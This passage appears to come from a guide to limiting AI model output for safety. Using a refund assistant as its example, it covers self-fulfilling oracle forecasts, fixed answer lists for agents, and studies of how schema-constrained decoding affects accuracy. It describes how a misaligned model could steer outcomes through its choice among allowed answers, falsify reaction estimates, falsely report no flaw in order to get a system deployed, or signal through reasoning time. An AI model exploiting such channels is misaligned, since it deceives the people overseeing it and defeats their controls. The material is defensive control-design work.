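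The first three forecasts are self-fulfilling. A model limited to answering "10%" or "90%" sends only one bit, and either answer would be accurate, but its choice determines whether the bank will probably survive. As in the deployment case, the model can do harm without a persuasive argument or a hidden plan, but here checking the forecast against the outcome wouldn't expose it.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same penalty, so the scoring rule gives the model no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. A forecast that a run is certain earns the lowest penalty because, although it is slightly wrong, it makes the outcome easier to predict.

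A strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting their true beliefs, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when it does, every such rule can reward an inaccurate forecast. If a forecast covers only two outcomes and has limited influence on them, a designer can choose a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is almost exactly accurate. No rule can guarantee this for three or more outcomes. Asking about fewer outcomes therefore makes honesty easier to reward, but a model rewarded for honesty could still choose between forecasting 10% and 90% if making either forecast would make it accurate.

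Limiting a model to a fixed list of answers removes one means of influence, its choice of wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with wide freedom in its wording may choose a phrasing that makes its prediction come true. When the prediction is a warning, people usually want to be able to prevent what it predicts.

Heitzig proposes removing the oracle's remaining choice by having software report a set of probabilities under a rule that the designers choose in advance. The rule selects the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if a reader adopted any part of the set.

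In Heitzig's example, a startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with some scattered values up to 40%. A second version of the rule must include every self-fulfilling forecast, so it reports 10% to 90%. That wide range avoids favouring one future over another but gives the founder little help in deciding what to do. The software also needs honest estimates of how people would react to each possible report, and a misaligned model could falsify those estimates.

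Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to train a model that has no preference about which future occurs. It learns from a fixed collection of statements, and training never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One reason is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not directly push it to do so. This is less reassuring when a single wrong answer is enough to cause harm, as with the payment system. The researchers describe what the training data must look like but do not give a complete method for preparing it.

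### Safer questions and shorter lists

An operator can restrict a model to questions whose answers can be checked independently. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles that work in a single field, such as mathematics. If a model supplies the solution to an equation, software can check it by substituting it into the equation. If the answer is only that a solution exists, the operator may have to trust it. A longer answer can therefore be safer than a shorter one, because it includes the evidence. Software can check that evidence and pass on only the verdict, so that nobody reads text that might be persuasive.

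The shop could ask the model for an input that makes the payment system fail, rather than whether the system is safe, because engineers can test the input. But a model whose aim is to get the system deployed can report that it found none.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend breaking a large question into small ones and checking each answer before asking the next. If success is hard to define, as when choosing a research project to fund, they suggest funding the oracle's choice and a random one, then comparing the two. This can show whether the oracle chooses well, but only after its choice has affected the world.

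Self-fulfilling answers need a test other than accuracy, because they turn out to be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke prefer questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. A question about tomorrow's rain meets this condition, but a question about a bank run doesn't, because predicting a run can cause one. The worst questions are those where predicting an unlikely outcome makes it likely. In that case, they write, the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

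The operator can also assume that the model will pick the worst answer on the list, and so list only answers whose consequences the operator could tolerate. The shop could replace "deploy" with "deploy to 1% of customers for a week", and have engineers ready to switch the system off. This limits the loss even if nobody detects the lie. But the shop has to know how bad each option could be, and a week may be long enough for a flaw to expose those customers' card details.

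Limiting the number of questions also helps. Compared with tossing a coin, each yes-or-no answer from the model can double the risk until the risk reaches 100%, so ten answers can multiply a very small risk by as much as 1,024. If the model settles only 5 of the 40 design choices and the engineers make the other 35 independently, it can multiply the risk by at most 32. Copies of the same model should share one limit on questions because they may have the same aims.

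### Why an agent with tools is not an oracle

The oracle proposal assumes that a person decides what to do with each answer. An agent with real tools acts without that decision, so a valid call to a refund tool moves money. The refund assistant isn't an oracle either, because its "approve" triggers a payment. A model that advises on deployment becomes an agent if the shop connects its "yes" to the software that installs the system.

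A typed interface without free text still confines an agent to a fixed list of actions and keeps persuasive text out of tool inputs, whatever the agent's aims. Ordinary software can also cap amounts and count tool calls.

The model still decides which permitted calls to make and when, so the developer has to consider the most harmful sequence of calls, not just the most harmful single answer.

Training a predictor to have no preferences doesn't remove this problem. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees cover harmful aims arising within the predictor, but that someone could still use it as part of an agent. In their own design, separate code supplies any agency the system needs. The predictor estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and the code blocks the action if the estimate is too high compared with the estimate for doing nothing. A shop that used this design to control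 payments would have to check that code, including the threshold for blocking a payment, as carefully as the predictor.

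## What restricted output costs in usefulness

Tightening the refund assistant's schema makes it less useful to honest customers. The format itself may lead the model to decide more cases wrongly. Some correct decisions may not fit the schema, and the model may invent a value the customer never gave. The shop also has to pay for designing and running the system. Researchers have argued most about the effect on accuracy.

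### The dispute over accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, comparing plain text with several kinds of format restriction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt asked for plain text, JSON, or JSON with particular fields.

| Model | Plain text | JSON | JSON with set fields |
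|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

No engine enforced these formats, so the losses came only from asking the models to use them. Broken formatting probably explains much of Claude's drop, since software could not parse 60% of its JSON answers on this test.

Results were better for classification. Gemini was much better at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses when it used JSON mode, a setting meant to make the output valid JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some errors.

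Kurt, of .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding, replied in *Say What You Mean*. He objected that the prompts differed between conditions. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. He also criticised the use of a second model to extract the answers. One set of recorded plain-text answers scored 35% with a strict matching rule, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more flexible rule.

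Kurt then reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Enforcing a format raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects, and from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names. Last Letter had only 150 questions, so the gain there was six more correct answers. The rerun suggests that enforcing a format doesn't greatly reduce accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that doing so improves accuracy.

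*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, following Kurt's prompts. With four engines, accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 3.7 percentage points. The highest scores came from Guidance, which some of the researchers develop. In all these tests the model wrote its reasoning in one field and then its answer in another, which mattered a great deal.

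### Reasoning before the answer

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but only 14 days for sale items. A customer asks for a refund on a sale lamp that arrived 17 days ago. If the schema puts the decision first, the output might be:

```
{"decision": "approve",
 "reasoning": "The lamp arrived 17 days ago, within the 30-day limit."}
```

With the reasoning first, it might be:

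```
{"reasoning": "The lamp arrived 17 days ago. Sale items have a 14-day limit.",
 "decision": "reject"}
```

In the first version, the model has to decide before it has written down the number of days or the limit for sale items. The explanation comes too late to change the decision and may only justify it. In the second version, both facts are already in the text when the model decides.

Tam and colleagues found this problem in their own data. On the Last Letter task, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode replies put the answer before the reasoning. An ordinary schema check wouldn't catch this, because the order of fields has no meaning in JSON. The shop needs an engine that enforces the order, or a separate reasoning step.

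In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explain why the reasoning tokens matter. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must compute its answer in one pass through those layers. Using a widely believed but unproved assumption in complexity theory, they prove that a model restricted this way can't solve some problems for inputs of every size. One example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. When the model can write intermediate steps, it can use them in later computation.

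Their remedy is to extend the grammar:

```
allowed output = free reasoning, then an answer from the original grammar
```

The final answer is as restricted as before. In their tests, the change raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The proof doesn't imply that a typical refund decision is too hard for one step, but applying a long policy with many exceptions might be.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) measured the effect on 100 hard mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The long form had fields for the known values, the approach, and each step with a check.

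| Model | Free text | Answer field only | One reasoning field added | Long form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 36.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.0 |

GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy when the format had only an answer field. Adding a single reasoning field restored it. The other models lost much less, but Fan requested the formats without enforcing them, so those models may have reasoned outside the JSON.

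When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to call a tool, the model usually wrote only the tool's inputs, without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Developers of agents should therefore let the model reason before a difficult call.

With the long form, Haiku reached its limit of 2,048 tokens on 49% of problems in a related test, and nearly all the unfinished answers were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, compared with 88.7% in free text. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, but its accuracy still fell by 28 points, so long forms can also do harm when the model has enough tokens to finish.

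Sonnet's result is less certain than the table suggests, because two later runs with the long form scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes these scores to a change in Anthropic's service but didn't establish the cause.

### Results from newer models

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcing it. The formats included a reasoning field, but the models often wrote less reasoning there than they would have in free text.

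Newer closed models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format, and little or nothing when the provider enforced JSON. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score by 59 points, because the model filled the fields with placeholders instead of solving the problems. Developers therefore have to test the exact combination of model and format they plan to use.

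The newest study, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), tested eleven open models in October 2026, using the same prompt with and without enforcement. Accuracy with enforcement matched or exceeded accuracy without it. The largest gain from restricting the answer itself was 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, when the schema required exactly four letters.

The two studies probably disagree partly because Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from a malformed reply, while Nguyen and colleagues counted the reply as wrong. Under the stricter rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 86.7% on GSM8K when the required JSON was enforced and zero when it wasn't, because without enforcement almost none of its replies matched the format. The stricter rule is the right one for a safety control, since the shop's software should discard malformed output.

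Nguyen and colleagues also proved that, for a given piece of reasoning, masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer, provided the schema allows that answer:

```
chance with masking = chance without masking / Z*

Z* = the probability of the allowed tokens at each step
     of the correct answer, multiplied together (at most 1)
```

The proof compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, in which an invalid answer counts as a failure. In the earlier example of the tokens "app" and "esc", masking raises the chance of "escalate" only from 9% to 10%, while checking and retrying raises it to 91%. The proof therefore doesn't show that masking is the most accurate way to enforce a format.

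Restricting output can reduce accuracy much more in small models. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, all the entries fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. When an engine enforced the same schema, all still fitted but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

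A shop running a model like this would do better to check the output afterwards. In Ray's test, that would have kept the higher accuracy. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, a paper from September 2026, also found valid but wrong answers, and the extent of the problem depended on the model's size.

Large models may also lose accuracy. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The gap was only seven problems, which could be chance, and it shrank to three when the model used extended thinking, a separate reasoning stage before its reply. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Their results suggest that a strong model loses little accuracy on ordinary tasks if it can reason before answering, but that developers should still measure the loss on hard tasks.

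### Keeping the reasoning away from the action

The simplest way for a developer to provide that room is to put a reasoning field before the answer. Developers can also turn on extended thinking, or have one call to the model write a free draft and a second convert it to the schema. Lee and colleagues found that using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Extended thinking improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), writing a draft first raised a very small model's share of correct, valid answers on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0%.

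All these methods bring back the free text that the schema was meant to exclude, and any of the three adversaries could exploit it. Software outside the model therefore has to remove the reasoning before the output reaches the user, an employee handling the case, or a model with tools. For the refund assistant, that software should pass on only the decision.

If a second model converts the draft, the shop should treat it as a quarantined model, with no tools and the same narrow schema, because an attacker may have influenced the text it reads.

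Discarding the model's reasoning doesn't hide how long it took to write, so a model that can reason for 10 tokens or 1,000 can still signal through the delay. To prevent this, the shop could release every decision after a fixed time, long enough for the longest reasoning it allows. It would then have to limit the reasoning and send unfinished cases to an employee.

The shop may want to keep the model's reasoning to investigate mistakes. It can store the reasoning where only auditors can read it, and have them check its claims against the order record. Copying it into the ordinary case notes would reopen the channel from the model to the employees who make decisions.

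### Decisions that don't fit the schema

More reasoning can't help if the schema has no place for the correct answer. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily claims deserve a partial refund. If the assistant can only output "approve", "reject" or "escalate", it can't settle those 100 correctly, so it can handle at most 90% of the claims itself. If it escalates those 100 and each takes an employee six minutes, the shop needs ten hours of staff time a day.

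The typed handoff in the bug-fixing trial lost correct repairs in a similar way. A better model might work around some missing information, but it can't complete a task that a policy forbids, as was the case for some AgentDojo tasks.

To find out whether the schema or the model is responsible, the shop can ask an experienced employee to decide past claims using only the permitted answers. If the employee can't express the right decision, the shop can add an option to the schema or have a person handle the case. If the employee can express it but the model doesn't, the shop should look at the prompt, how much room the model has to reason, or the model itself.

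Adding refunds of 25%, 50% and 75% would give the schema six answers instead of three. Its capacity would rise only slightly, from 1.58 bits to 2.58, and many more customers could get a correct decision. A free-text field for special cases would help even more customers, but it would remove most of the protection.

### Fields with no way to say "unknown"

A schema can also force the model to answer a question that the input doesn't answer. Suppose the shop adds a required `damage` field with the values "broken", "scratched" and "missing part". A customer writes only that the lamp is "no good". The model still has to return one of the three values, so it makes up the type of damage, and the result looks the same as one based on a clear description.

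The proof by Nguyen and colleagues makes an exception for such cases. If the schema excludes the correct answer, the chance of producing it is zero. An "unknown" option makes a correct answer possible, but the model may not choose it. The accuracy tests described above provide little evidence of how often it would, because their questions all have answers.

The multiple-choice tests by Chen, Wu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. With a refusal option added, GPT-4o almost stopped giving harmful help, but Llama-3.1-8B rarely chose the option. The tests used harmful requests, so the figures may not carry over to missing facts. The tests do show that models can differ greatly in whether they use an option the schema provides.

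The shop therefore has to test the "unknown" option on its own cases and count both the invented values and the extra follow-ups. Suppose 150 of 1,000 messages don't describe the damage. Without "unknown", the model invents a value for all 150. With it, the model might correctly choose "unknown" for 120 of them, but also choose it for 40 messages that do describe the damage. Invented values fall from 150 to 30, but the shop has to follow up on 160 messages instead of none.

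The option needs a clear meaning. "Not stated" means the shop should ask the customer, while "other" means the customer described damage that isn't on the list. If one value covers both, an employee has to reread the message to find out what to do. In a number field, an empty value is safer than zero, which ordinary software might treat as a real amount.

### The work of building and running it

Someone has to anticipate the answers the shop will need, describe them to the model and keep the prompt and schema consistent. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the engine allowed only other words, such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, even though the permitted words could express the same judgement. A developer who renames an enum value should therefore update the prompt and rerun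 the tests.

The engine must also support the schema. In early 2025, Geng and colleagues found that OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of a set of large, complicated schemas from GitHub. The Guidance engine accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41%. OpenAI's service was reliable on the schemas it accepted, so developers could avoid most failures by simplifying their schemas, which may mean moving some rules into ordinary code.

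Running time varies widely between engines. The table gives the same study's median times for schemas that describe tool inputs, using Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. The engines have changed since then, but the comparison shows how much speed depends on the software.

| Engine | Preparing the schema | Time to first token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.10 s | 15.4 ms |
| Guidance | Under 0.01 s | 0.24 s | 6.4 ms |
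| Llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 0.20 s | 30.0 ms |
| Outlines | 3.48 s | 3.65 s | 30.3 ms |

Guidance produced later tokens faster than the model did without an engine, because it can fill in text with only one valid form, such as a field name, without running the model. By contrast, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding made small models take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on GSM8K. Preparation time matters most for agents that are given new tools with each request.

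For a short decision, the reasoning usually adds more time than the constrained decoding engine. At 15.4 milliseconds per token, 300 tokens of reasoning take 4.6 seconds, while the eight or so tokens of the decision take about 0.12 seconds. Converting a draft with a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, according to Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that switches from free reasoning to the schema within one output. It added fewer than 15 tokens and needed the engine only for the final answer.

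The shop could save money by letting the assistant decide simple claims immediately and reason at length only about difficult ones. Ordinary software should sort the claims, using facts such as the price and the delivery date. If the model chose when to reason, an attacker could plant an instruction to skip the reasoning.
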